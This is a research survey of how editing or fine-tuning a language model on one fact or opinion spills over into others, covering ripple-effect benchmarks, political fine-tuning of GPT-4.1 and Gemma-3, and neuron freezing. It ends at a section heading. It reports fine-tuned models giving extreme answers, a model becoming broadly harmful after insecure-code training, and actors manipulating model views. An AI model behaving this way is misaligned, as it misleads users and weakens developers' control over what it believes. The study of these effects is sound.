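In-context editing depends on how well the model reasons. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples that break a question into steps. On RippleEdits, this raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B from 82.0% to 89.8%. With the older GPT-J, the same method reached only 47.5%, slightly below ROME and MEMIT. The edit also lasts only while the new fact is in the prompt, so a developer who wants a lasting change of opinion would have to include the instruction every time.

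Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit. It gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering 45%, with phrases such as "a mystery", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text for the other 34.5%. Most of these answers had changed without being correct, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the edit has spread. Similarly, if a model's view on tax credits moves after training on the minimum wage, that doesn't show that it inferred one view from the other.

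### Newer methods

Park and colleagues ran RippleEdits on 100 edits about popular subjects, making one edit at a time. Their method, SUIT, removes from the key whatever many subjects have in common. It also restricts the change in the value to two directions, meant to make the new object more likely and the old one less likely. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
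|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit rarely updates the facts that follow from an edit, scoring 0.210 for logical generalisation. Its preservation score of 1.000 overstates how well it protects old knowledge, because preservation covers only other objects of the same relation, such as Prince's other siblings. RippleEdits has about one preservation question for every two popular edits, so the perfect score probably rests on about 50 questions. Relation specificity is closer to what most people mean by leaving other facts alone, and AlphaEdit got about two in five of those questions wrong. All three methods failed every question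 that approached the edit from another subject.

SUIT also did worse than AlphaEdit on relation specificity, which covers other facts about the edited subject. It did far better on the strict specificity score, which covers other subjects, with 74.2% against 31.0% after 1,000 edits. A method can evidently improve on one without improving on the other. A developer changing a model's opinion on the minimum wage would therefore need to check both other questions about low pay and distant topics such as immigration.

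In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues treat updating and preservation as a single problem, because the same change to the weights determines both. For each edit, they list the linked facts that should change and those that should stay. They first tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.53% of the facts that should change, but lost 64.74% of the facts that should stay. Damage was more common when the keys of the facts to be kept were close to the key of the edit or clustered tightly together. The researchers note that these are correlations, because they didn't vary the keys experimentally.

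Their method chooses the new values for the edit and all its linked facts together, before it changes any weights. It minimises

Σ −log P(oᵢ* given vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The P term is small when each planned value vᵢ makes the model produce the right new object oᵢ*. The α term penalises large changes, and the penalty grows with dᵢ, which measures how closely the fact's key resembles the key of any fact that should stay. The β term discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, since one matrix can't easily map similar keys to very different values. If the planned values still fail to produce the right objects, the method does not make the edit.

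On 839 popular edits, the method scored at least 7.0% higher than the best rival, in relative terms, on every measure of updating or preservation. On LLaMA3, logical generalisation reached 72.1%, against 63.1% for the best rival, and relation specificity reached 72.4%, against 58.7%. The edit itself succeeded slightly less often than with AlphaEdit (96.2% against 99.2%), partly because the method refused 3.7% of the requests. Relation specificity fell to 56.1% without the α part, and logical generalisation fell to 61.2% without the β part, which suggests that each part does what it was designed to do.

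AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation in this experiment, which isn't comparable with its 0.210 in the table, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the linked facts as well as the edit. They acknowledge that testing on linked facts not used in the editing would show more clearly whether the method generalises. For an opinion, the need for two lists is a greater obstacle. The developer would have to say in advance which views should change along with support for a $17 minimum wage, what the new views should be, and which views should stay.

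### When nobody can draw up the lists

Even when an edit changes a fact rather than an opinion, it can be unclear which linked facts should change and which should stay. Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with model editing, four of which bear directly on opinions.

One difficulty is that the effect new information should have depends on background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should raise one's confidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. How much it should do so depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far was black and the apple was the last unseen object in the world, seeing it proves that all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain, it is almost no evidence. To judge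 how a model responds to new information, an evaluator therefore has to know what the model believed beforehand, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked this. In the minimum-wage case, one such background belief is the model's estimate of how many low-paid workers live in poor families.

New information can also fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. There is no agreed way to assign probabilities to these options. The same difficulty arises within RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new brother should not change who his mother is, but one of their rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. If the database lists a different mother for the new brother, these two requirements conflict, and the edit doesn't determine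 how to resolve the conflict. The example of the president has a milder version of this problem. A model that learns only that Trump is president might name Mike Pence as his vice president, and the edit doesn't mention JD Vance. For an opinion, training a model only to reject a federal minimum wage of $7.25 would leave open whether the model should favour $12, $17, $25 or no federal minimum.

The problem is worse because an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, supporting evidence or a conversation that would explain it. A person who heard it would want to know whether someone had moved the tower or the speaker was joking. The source also determines whether the model should accept the claim at all, since developers want it to accept their corrections but doubt false claims from users. In the usual tests, nothing indicates whether the edit comes from a developer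 or a user. It is similarly unclear whether the model should treat the 200 answers about the minimum wage as evidence about good policy or as an instruction about what to say.

The fourth problem is labelling, because when a link is only probable, someone has to decide how probable. For the newly discovered vertebrate that might be venomous, an evaluator could ask several experts and take the average or majority answer. Hase and colleagues warn that either would misrepresent the experts if their answers fell into two separate groups. Opinions are especially likely to split this way. In the tax-credit calculation, a reader who thinks the credit and the minimum wage work together ends with a credence of 0.75 in expanding the credit, and one who thinks they compete ends with 0.35. With equal numbers of each, the average label would be 0.55, which none of them holds.

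### A test with an exact answer

To get around these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took real names and facts from Wikidata and set up five dependencies between pairs of relations. A person's place of education affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. Someone who attended an architecture school is likely but not certain to be an architect.

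They then generated sentences about this world. For each person and relation, they drew the object several times at random, with the odds set by the dependencies, so the sentences sometimes disagreed. They added sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and others that call a statement true or false. The corpus had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 true facts. They trained a small transformer, the standard type of language model, on this corpus alone. It had 83 million parameters and memorised more than 90% of the facts.

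The standard came from a separate Bayesian model. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible object, adds 1 for each sentence that names that object, and divides each count by the total. Suppose there are only three colleges, and the corpus has eight sentences in which a woman attended the first, one in which she attended the second and none in which she attended the third. The counts are 9, 2 and 1, so the probability that she attended the third college is 1/12, or about 0.08. The edit is added as further evidence, in some cases with the weight of 1,000 sentences. With that weight, an edit placing her at the third college raises the probability to 1,001/1,012, or about 0.99.

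The Bayesian model then computes her probable occupation by averaging over the colleges with the law of total probability, as in the tax-credit calculation. If 60% of people from the third college are politicians, and 5% of people from the other two, the probability that she is a politician rises from about 0.10 to about 0.59. These figures are invented to illustrate the paper's method. The corpus determines the strength of the link here, which was an assumption in the tax-credit calculation.

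The researchers prepared 5,000 test cases and edited the transformer with a light form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated. Her most probable occupation in the Bayesian model then changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learnt the new place of education, but its output for her occupation did not change to match. The edit didn't even carry over to the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

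Over all the edits, the transformer scored very well on the usual measures of success and locality, because accuracy on the edited fact rose from 96% to 100% and accuracy on facts about other people hardly changed. But accuracy on other facts about the same person fell from 93% to 76%, because some of those answers should have changed. When the Bayesian model's answer to the linked question changed, the transformer's accuracy dropped from 97% to 1%. The average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

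This striking failure comes from only one editing method and a very small model, which had not learnt what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The standard also depends on the rules of the artificial world. In real life, someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer would still believe it after learning that she had attended a different college. In the artificial world that is a mistake, because occupations are drawn according to education alone.

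Another, more general reason to expect poor results is that training doesn't require a model to absorb a new fact and revise the rest of what it knows. The model learns to predict text from a fixed body of data, and later training on human ratings also uses a fixed set of judgments. Hase and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if a few steps of fine-tuning set off a process of revision that the model never had to learn. They also mention some contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

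Newer editing methods do better, but the problem remains. In 2025, AlphaEdit and SUIT still missed most logical consequences. The method from Huang and colleagues does much better, but the linked facts are supplied to it. Neither experiment compares a model's probabilities with a Bayesian standard, so neither shows whether newer methods handle consequences that are only likely, which matter most for opinions. The models were also small by present standards. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME did better on larger models, but they doubted that size alone would be enough.

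### Why opinions are harder to sort

All these experiments rely on rules for deciding which neighbouring facts should change and which should stay. Cohen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, Huang and colleagues used logical rules, and Hase and colleagues built the rules into their world. Some of the rules are imperfect. For example, the rule that siblings share both parents fails for half-siblings. But people can usually agree on the rules without first agreeing about politics.

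Trying to write a RippleEdits entry for the opinion that Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17 shows how far the approach carries over from facts to opinions. Subject aliasing is easy, because the model should give the same answer about "the federal wage floor". Logical generalisation works for anything the opinion entails or contradicts, so the model should stop agreeing that the minimum ought to stay at $7.25. Compositionality also works, because the model should approve of the wage figure in Bernie Sanders's bill when asked about it. The model's opinions on gun laws can go on the list of things that should stay the same.

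The entry has no clear correct answers for tax credits, job losses and union agreements. No rule connects support for a $17 minimum wage with support for a larger tax credit in the way that a rule connects the president with the first lady. An evaluator who marks the old answer on tax credits as correct assumes that the two policies are unrelated or that any effects cancel out. Expecting more support for the credit means siding with the Economic Policy Institute, while expecting less means siding with the economists who see the policies as competitors. Most of the opinions a developer would worry about also lack a rule that determines which related answers should change.

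An evaluator could avoid taking sides by using the model's own links as the standard. Hase and colleagues describe earlier work by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, who compared a model's probabilities after an update with its earlier probabilities rather than with those of an ideal reasoner. For the minimum wage, the evaluator would ask the model before the fine-tuning how good an idea a bigger tax credit would be if a $17 minimum were right, and if it were wrong. The answers would determine how far its opinion on tax credits ought to move. This would work only if the model gave steady answers to such questions, and it would carry over any mistakes in the model's links.

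## Training on economics answers: how far other opinions move

Graham and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the minimum-wage example. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on answers to economics questions. They then measured its opinions on crime, history, food and other subjects that the answers never mention, and found spillover in almost all of them. They didn't ask how much of the spillover the new economic views could justify, but their figures give a partial answer.

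### The training data and the score

The researchers wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, and trained a separate model on each of the three sets. One question is which tax base is best for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer is to tax consumption at low rates, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is to tax income and wealth progressively, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All the answers are in dry, academic prose. The researchers used a keyword filter and a manual check to keep other topics out.

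GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. It gave each answer to a new question a score from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p, the shift is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers, five in the main results. A negative shift is a move to the right. The shift for a category is the average over its questions. On economics questions outside the training set, the original model scored 0.54, the right-trained model 0.31 and the left-trained model 0.80, so the training worked about equally well in both directions.

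The remaining questions fall into three groups: ten ideological categories, ranging from criminal justice to cultural taste; eight everyday categories, on topics such as food and holidays; and a control group of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The table gives the shifts in the ideological categories, with 95% confidence intervals. The middle column shows results for another model, which the researchers trained on the same right-leaning answers reworded in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone.

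| Category | Right-leaning, academic tone | Right-leaning, chat tone | Left-leaning, academic tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and nature | −0.25 (−0.34 to −0.16) | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.17) | +0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) |
| Education | −0.21 (−0.31 to −0.11) | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.16) | +0.19 (0.13 to 0.25) |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.06) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.26) |
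| Criminal justice | −0.32 (−0.42 to −0.22) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) | +0.20 (0.15 to 0.24) |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.15) | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.04) | +0.20 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Science and technology | −0.18 (−0.25 to −0.11) | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.04) | +0.21 (0.17 to 0.24) |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.09) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.06) | +0.16 (0.12 to 0.21) |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.25) |
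| Personal relationships | −0.19 (−0.25 to −0.12) | −0.14 (−0.19 to −0.08) | +0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) | +0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) |

None of the intervals includes zero. The effect also appeared in the everyday categories, but scores on the control questions barely changed, so fine-tuning doesn't shift the score on every question. The training didn't damage the models in general either, since all three scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

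A judge model may have political leanings, so the researchers repeated the test without one. They turned 159 questions into a choice between two lettered options, one left-coded and one right-coded, and counted each model's picks. The left-trained model chose the left-coded option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-trained model 23%. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained models was 61 percentage points both overall and on cultural taste.

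### Which shifts could follow from the economics

Some of this movement has an obvious justification. The right-leaning answers express confidence in markets and scepticism about government intervention. Both views count against environmental regulation and in favour of letting parents choose schools, so a model that accepted them should move right on the environment and education, and perhaps on health care. The link to criminal justice is less clear. An economist might argue that longer sentences deter crime because people respond to incentives, but the case for taxing consumption has no bearing on whether people respond to the threat of a longer sentence. Personal relationships, cultural taste, history before 1900, food and holidays have at most an associative link with tax policy.

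Opinions on the environment, education and health moved only slightly further than opinions on history, relationships and taste. In the right-trained model, the first three moved by −0.21 on average and the other three by −0.17. In the left-trained model, the averages were +0.20 and +0.19. Evidential links to the new economic views probably did not produce most of this movement, because they would have moved the first three much further.

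The change of tone separates the categories better. The chat-tone answers make the same points as the academic ones, so they should justify the same conclusions. On the environment and education, the shift to the right was the same size in both tones. On criminal justice it shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, and on cultural taste it roughly halved, so much of the shift in those categories depended on the tone of the answers. The shift on health also halved, which doesn't fit the pattern.

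A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 right-leaning answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and household tasks. After training on the mixture, the model still leaned clearly further right on the environment (−0.10) and very slightly further right on science (−0.04), but the shifts in the other eight categories were too small to distinguish from zero. The extra data may have helped confine the change to economics, or it may simply have weakened the training. The researchers don't report how far the mixed model moved on economics, which would help distinguish the two. Mixing was also less effective with left-leaning answers, as about half the shift remained and all ten categories still moved.

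Other results are hard to explain by links between the views themselves. The researchers trained another model on 100 questions about music, with answers in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country songs. It moved right by an average of 0.22 across the ten categories, slightly more than the model trained on right-leaning economics, which moved 0.20. Liking country music isn't a reason to favour longer prison sentences. A few of the music answers do express values, such as a dislike of filthy lyrics, but they do little to justify a shift of 0.30 on criminal justice.

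Another check included gun laws, the standard example of an associative link with the minimum wage. The researchers gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained models was widest on a 2020 survey about guns, at 0.24. It was 0.14 on economic inequality, which is much closer to what the training covered, and the models did not differ on views of government. On a 2017 survey about guns, the gap was 0.11.

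The oddest shift involved the words "left" and "right". Graham and colleagues asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. When the choice was between left and right, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-trained model 49.0% and the left-trained model 36.1%. The right-trained model also chose starboard over port 58.0% of the time, up from 46.8% before training, but neither trained model changed its preference between east and west. The effect is small, but no economic premise could justify it.

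Sorting by whole category is crude, because one category can contain several kinds of question. The right-trained model's answer about immigrants was that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages and burdens public finances for decades. Right-leaning economics could support this disputed economic claim. The model's answer about Asian people was that groups differ in behaviour for substantially hereditary reasons, a claim that no premise about markets supports.

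### Extreme answers

Extreme answers are another test of whether the model adopted one coherent ideology. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to probe for hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 for hard-left views, such as denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
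|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-trained | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-trained | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The right-trained model's score rose slightly more on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones, although a model that had simply become a free-market conservative should be at least as unwilling as before to excuse the gulag. The score measures how extreme an answer is, not which side it takes, so extreme anti-communist answers could explain part of the rise. But the balanced model's score also rose on both sets, even though its training answers took no side, and on the hard-right prompts it rose exactly as much as the right-trained model's.

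A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the model's resistance to leading prompts. Many of the 170 prompts present a bigoted or violent claim as already agreed or request an argument for one, and the original model tends to decline or correct the user. None of the 200 economics answers contains a refusal or a correction. Training on them four times could teach the model to answer whatever it is asked, in a confident academic voice, without giving it any new opinion about the gulag.

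The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of the eight prompts that only ask "What do you think about" a group or topic. The original and balanced models volunteered no extreme answers, and the left-trained model did so 1% of the time. The right-trained model did so 28% of the time, though the interval is wide (7% to 48%). Weaker resistance can therefore explain the balanced model's scores but not all of the right-trained model's behavior, since that model had also acquired some extreme views. Tone also made a large difference, as the rate was only 2% after training on the chat-tone answers.

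### Prompting with the same answers

If the extra movement came from reasoning about the economics, the original model should be able to do some of that reasoning when the answers are in its prompt. Graham and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. They put five of the training answers in the original model's prompt and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values "across all topics — not just economics". They repeated this with five different draws of examples.

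On economics, prompting moved the model almost as much as training did, by −0.22 and +0.22. On the ten other categories, the left-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by +0.15 on average, about three-quarters of the effect of training. The right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved it 0.11 to the left, whereas training moved it 0.31 to the right.

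Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting takes little compute and previews the direction in which training will move a model. That holds for the left-leaning answers but hardly for the right-leaning ones. When prompted with five right-leaning answers, the original model imitated them on economics but kept its position on crime. Five answers are less evidence than 200, and the model's earlier safety training may have suppressed right-leaning answers on sensitive topics. Still, the result makes it less likely that the model's shift on crime after training was inferred from the economics answers.

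### Balanced answers and a smaller model

The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten categories, by between 0.02 and 0.11. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-coded implications compared with the original model's views. The model may instead have learnt to be balanced. The original model was slightly left of the midpoint on economics, at 0.54, and the training moved it to 0.50.

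The researchers' replication on Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, supports this second explanation. Before training, the model scored between 0.57 and 0.65 in the ten categories. After training on the balanced answers, it scored between 0.51 and 0.55 in all ten, closer to the midpoint in each. But when the model had to choose between a right-coded and a left-coded option, balanced training lowered its share of left-coded choices from 39% to 32%, further from an even split. Both explanations may be partly correct.

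Gemma-3's other opinions moved less than GPT-4.1's. Training on left-leaning answers moved them by +0.09 on average, and training on right-leaning answers moved them by −0.04, less than the −0.06 from balanced answers. The forced-choice results were in a more intuitive order, as Gemma-3 made 46% left-coded choices after left-leaning training and 21% after right-leaning training. Right-leaning training moved Gemma-3 by about −0.11 on criminal justice and −0.12 on education but only −0.02 on the environment, so the steady environmental shift in GPT-4.1 may be specific to that model.

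A developer should therefore compare a trained model with a balanced one as well as with the original. On criminal justice, the right-trained GPT-4.1 ended 0.32 to the right of the original but only 0.21 to the right of the balanced model. The balanced model had also moved 0.11 to the right, so that part of the shift did not come from the opinion that the developer wanted to teach.

### Sports teams

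*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used training data with no political content. Terry trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, each on about 100 questions and answers about the model's favourite sports team. One version learnt to name teams from coastal states, and the other learnt to name teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal version would become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative.

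Terry tested this with nine questions he had registered in advance, on subjects such as abortion, gun rights, immigration and the two main parties. The models answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, and he compared the probabilities they gave to each digit. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. The trained versions spread theirs much more widely, but their answers mostly shifted in the same direction. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and both supported abortion, a liberal one. Both also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original gave 9 with near certainty.

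Terry suggests that the training may have taught both versions to express opinions at all. The original model answers that it has no personal views, but every training example states a preference without hesitation. He also suggests that the training might have made the models less coherent, in which case some of the new answers are noise. When he asked for reasons, the Southern version once replied that its answer of 1 for gay marriage should have been a 9. Training a third version to name a favourite colour or dessert would help to separate these effects from those specific to sports or regions.

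Terry's results are also a reason not to count every change after fine-tuning as a change of opinion. If a developer's minimum-wage examples train a model to stop declining political questions, its answers on gun laws will change even if nothing in the model connects the two subjects. The apparent new stance may be a leaning that the model already had but did not express, or it may be noise.

### Spillover as inference about a speaker

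The best argument that spillover is reasonable is based on how language models learn. During initial training, they predict text by many different people, each of whom is fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and habits of style that persist across one speaker's documents, and points out that inferring the persona makes the speaker's next words easier to predict.

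Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same idea to later training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a chatbot's answers come from a character, the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about that character. In their view, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this could produce spillover without any faulty reasoning. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a speaker being progressive or conservative. A progressive has a 0.9 probability of supporting a $17 minimum wage and the same probability of supporting stricter gun laws. For a conservative, both probabilities are 0.3. Before any evidence, the probability that the speaker supports stricter gun laws is 0.60. Once the speaker endorses the $17 minimum wage, the probability that the speaker is progressive rises,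 by Bayes's rule, to 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The probability of support for stricter gun laws then rises to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

This account explains several of the results better than links between the views do. An academic tone and a taste for country music are both evidence about who is speaking, though neither is a reason for any policy. Graham and colleagues say on their conference poster that they don't yet know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. For example, the right-trained model engaged with race science when a prompt presented it academically but resisted conspiracy theories. Marks and colleagues add evidence from outside politics. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly harmful, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because complying with that request isn't evidence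 that the character is bad.

The account doesn't explain a link between right-wing economic views and turning right at forks in the road, since people with those views aren't known for doing so. If sports loyalties are evidence about the speaker's politics, they should have pushed Terry's two models apart. One could reply that both models inferred a blunt speaker with strong opinions, but the account predicts very little if we can choose a speaker to fit any result afterward. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds a further complication by showing that assistants absorb traits from characters they resemble, even when the training data are third-person stories about humans, which give no direct evidence about the Assistant.

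Even where the account is right, it justifies predicting a speaker's opinions, not the opinions themselves. A pollster who learns that a voter supports a $17 minimum wage should raise her estimate that the voter also wants stricter gun laws, but neither she nor the voter has learnt anything about whether such laws are a good idea. In a fine-tuned model, it is easy to confuse the claim that the speaker favours stricter gun laws with the claim that Congress should pass them, because the model outputs its prediction of what the speaker would say as its own answer.

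A defender could reply that a model's only opinions are those of the character. Marks and colleagues think it more sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant than to the underlying model, and Hase and colleagues describe a similar view, that language models simulate agents and only those agents have beliefs. If so, training has replaced one character with another. The new character may have good reasons for its view on guns, but training never gave the old one a reason to change its mind. According to *Are language models rational?*, fine-tuning isn't a rational way for a model to change its beliefs, although the resulting beliefs should still be coherent with one another.

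The inference also rests on the false assumption that the 200 answers are a sample of an ordinary speaker's opinions, from which the others can be guessed. In the minimum-wage example, a developer wrote the answers to change one opinion and wants the others to stay the same. Correlations among American voters' opinions are therefore a poor guide to a character the developer is designing not to follow them.

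### Measuring the legitimate share

An evaluator who takes the model's own links between opinions as the standard, as suggested earlier for tax credits, can also measure how much of the spillover is legitimate updating. The evaluator takes the model's credence in another opinion before training, conditional on the $17 minimum and conditional on its negation, and multiplies the difference by the change in the model's credence in the $17 minimum. The result is the shift that the links imply, which the evaluator can compare with the shift that training produced.

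The table gives worked examples for three views, using invented figures for a model whose credence in the $17 minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The justified part is the smaller of the implied and observed shifts if both are in the same direction, and zero otherwise.

| View | Credence if $17 is right | Credence if $17 is wrong | Implied shift | Observed shift | Justified part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
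| Congress should expand the tax credit | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.35 | +0.50 | 0.35 |
| Congress should pass stricter gun laws | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.07 | +0.20 | 0.07 |
| A $17 minimum would eliminate many jobs | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The justified parts add up to 0.52 and the observed shifts to 0.80, so the legitimate share is 65%. Views on the tax credit and guns moved too far, while the job forecast moved too little. The evaluator should also report the separate rows, because a single percentage would hide the forecast's shortfall.

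An evaluator could word the questions in two ways. Questions that begin "Suppose a $17 minimum wage is the right policy" test the link between two views, while questions that begin "Suppose someone supports a $17 minimum wage" test what the model expects such a person to believe. The evaluator could use both and compute an implied shift from each. If the questions about a person predicted the observed shifts much better, that would be good evidence that training had changed the model's character and not only its opinion on wages.

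The measurement could go wrong in several ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) warns that comparing a model with a Bayesian standard means little if the model's stated probabilities contradict one another, and checks for this within one conversation and across separate ones. Hase and colleagues add that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer 80% of the time or by always saying it is 80% sure, and nobody knows which better reflects its credence. The 200 examples also assert many premises besides the $17 figure, so the evaluator would have to ask about the main ones together. If the model has learned to associate opinions on wages with opinions on guns, its conditional judgements may reflect that association rather than an evidential link.

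No published study appears to have made this comparison for political fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues made a similar comparison for factual edits, but they took their standard from an artificial world. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, elicited degrees of belief from models and scored how well the models revised them, but these models were also trained on synthetic text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares expected with observed updates in ordinary language models from five families and finds a closer match in larger and more capable ones. However, those models read the evidence in a prompt, and the few-shot results suggest that training may work quite differently. The score is also a correlation, so it would be perfect even if every opinion moved three times as far as it should.

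The experiment would need little computing time and little new material. Graham and colleagues trained all their versions of Gemma-3 in about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor, and they release their training answers and test questions, though not their trained models. The main addition would be a set of conditional questions for the model to answer before training.

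## Freezing shared political neurons to keep a stance on its topic

One way to reduce spillover is to find the neurons that influence a model's political stance across topics and freeze them during training. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that does this and tested it on four open models, where it removed between a third and two-fifths of the shift in stance on other topics. Some of that shift may be legitimate updating, so it may not be right to remove all of it.

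### Six topics and 6,000 questions

The training data come from *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, in which Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied whether political training on one topic affects a model's stance on others. Their dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions on the six topics that Zhang and colleagues later used, with guns included under crime. They started from Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write more, discarding any that closely resembled an existing one. GPT-4 then answered each question twice in under 100 words, once from a left-leaning view and once from a right-leaning one, without naming either side.

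Chen and colleagues trained two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on sets of about 1,000 answers, each covering one topic from one political side. GPT-4 labelled the trained model's new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the average label measured its stance on a topic. Training on right-leaning answers about the economy moved GPT-3.5's stance on race from −0.82 to +0.70, about as far as training on right-leaning answers about race did (+0.69). This is partly because the training answers about race were mild; GPT-4 labelled only 53% of them right-leaning and most of the others neutral.

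The movement didn't always follow the training. Right-leaning answers about immigration moved Llama-2-7B's stance on guns about 0.2 to the left.

Chen and colleagues saw all this as a security problem. In *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, Blumenthal (2024) quotes one of them, Kristina Lerman, on the danger that parties, activists or companies could manipulate models to spread their views. Spillover would help them, since a small dataset on one topic shifts a model's stance on several others. A developer who wants to change only one stance needs to prevent spillover.

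### Finding the shared neurons

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a number called its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron affects later layers and, through them, the next word. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some neurons encode a political leaning on every topic and others on only one. Fine-tuning on race would then shift the model's stance on the economy because it changes the general neurons as well as those specific to race.

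To find them, the researchers train two copies of a model on each topic, one on the left-leaning answers and one on the right-leaning answers. Both copies then process the same questions and answers, and the researchers compare each neuron's activations in the two copies. Its activation difference score is

score = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² ÷ N ),

where a_right and a_left are its activations on one token of an answer, and N is the number of such tokens. If the activations differ by 0.6 on half the tokens and are equal on the rest, the score is √0.18, or about 0.42. Comparing the two trained copies with each other, and not with the original model, removes whatever both kinds of training teach. That includes a general willingness to state opinions, which Terry suspected of causing some of the changes he found after training on sports teams.

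For each topic, the researchers keep the highest-scoring neurons, about 5% of the total. Neurons that appear in the sets for all six topics are general political neurons:

G = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃ ∩ N₄ ∩ N₅ ∩ N₆.

Removing the general neurons from a topic's set leaves its topic-specific neurons. General neurons make up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so roughly seven in eight of the neurons that differ most between the left-trained and right-trained copies are the same for every training topic. Six unrelated sets would have almost no neurons in common.

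The labels are imprecise. A neuron that scores highly for crime, race, immigration, gender and the economy but not for science counts as topic-specific for each of those five topics, rather than as general. The score also doesn't adjust for how large a neuron's activations usually are. A neuron with large activations on all text could differ a lot between any two copies of a model, and qualify as general without having much to do with politics.

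### Transplanting activations

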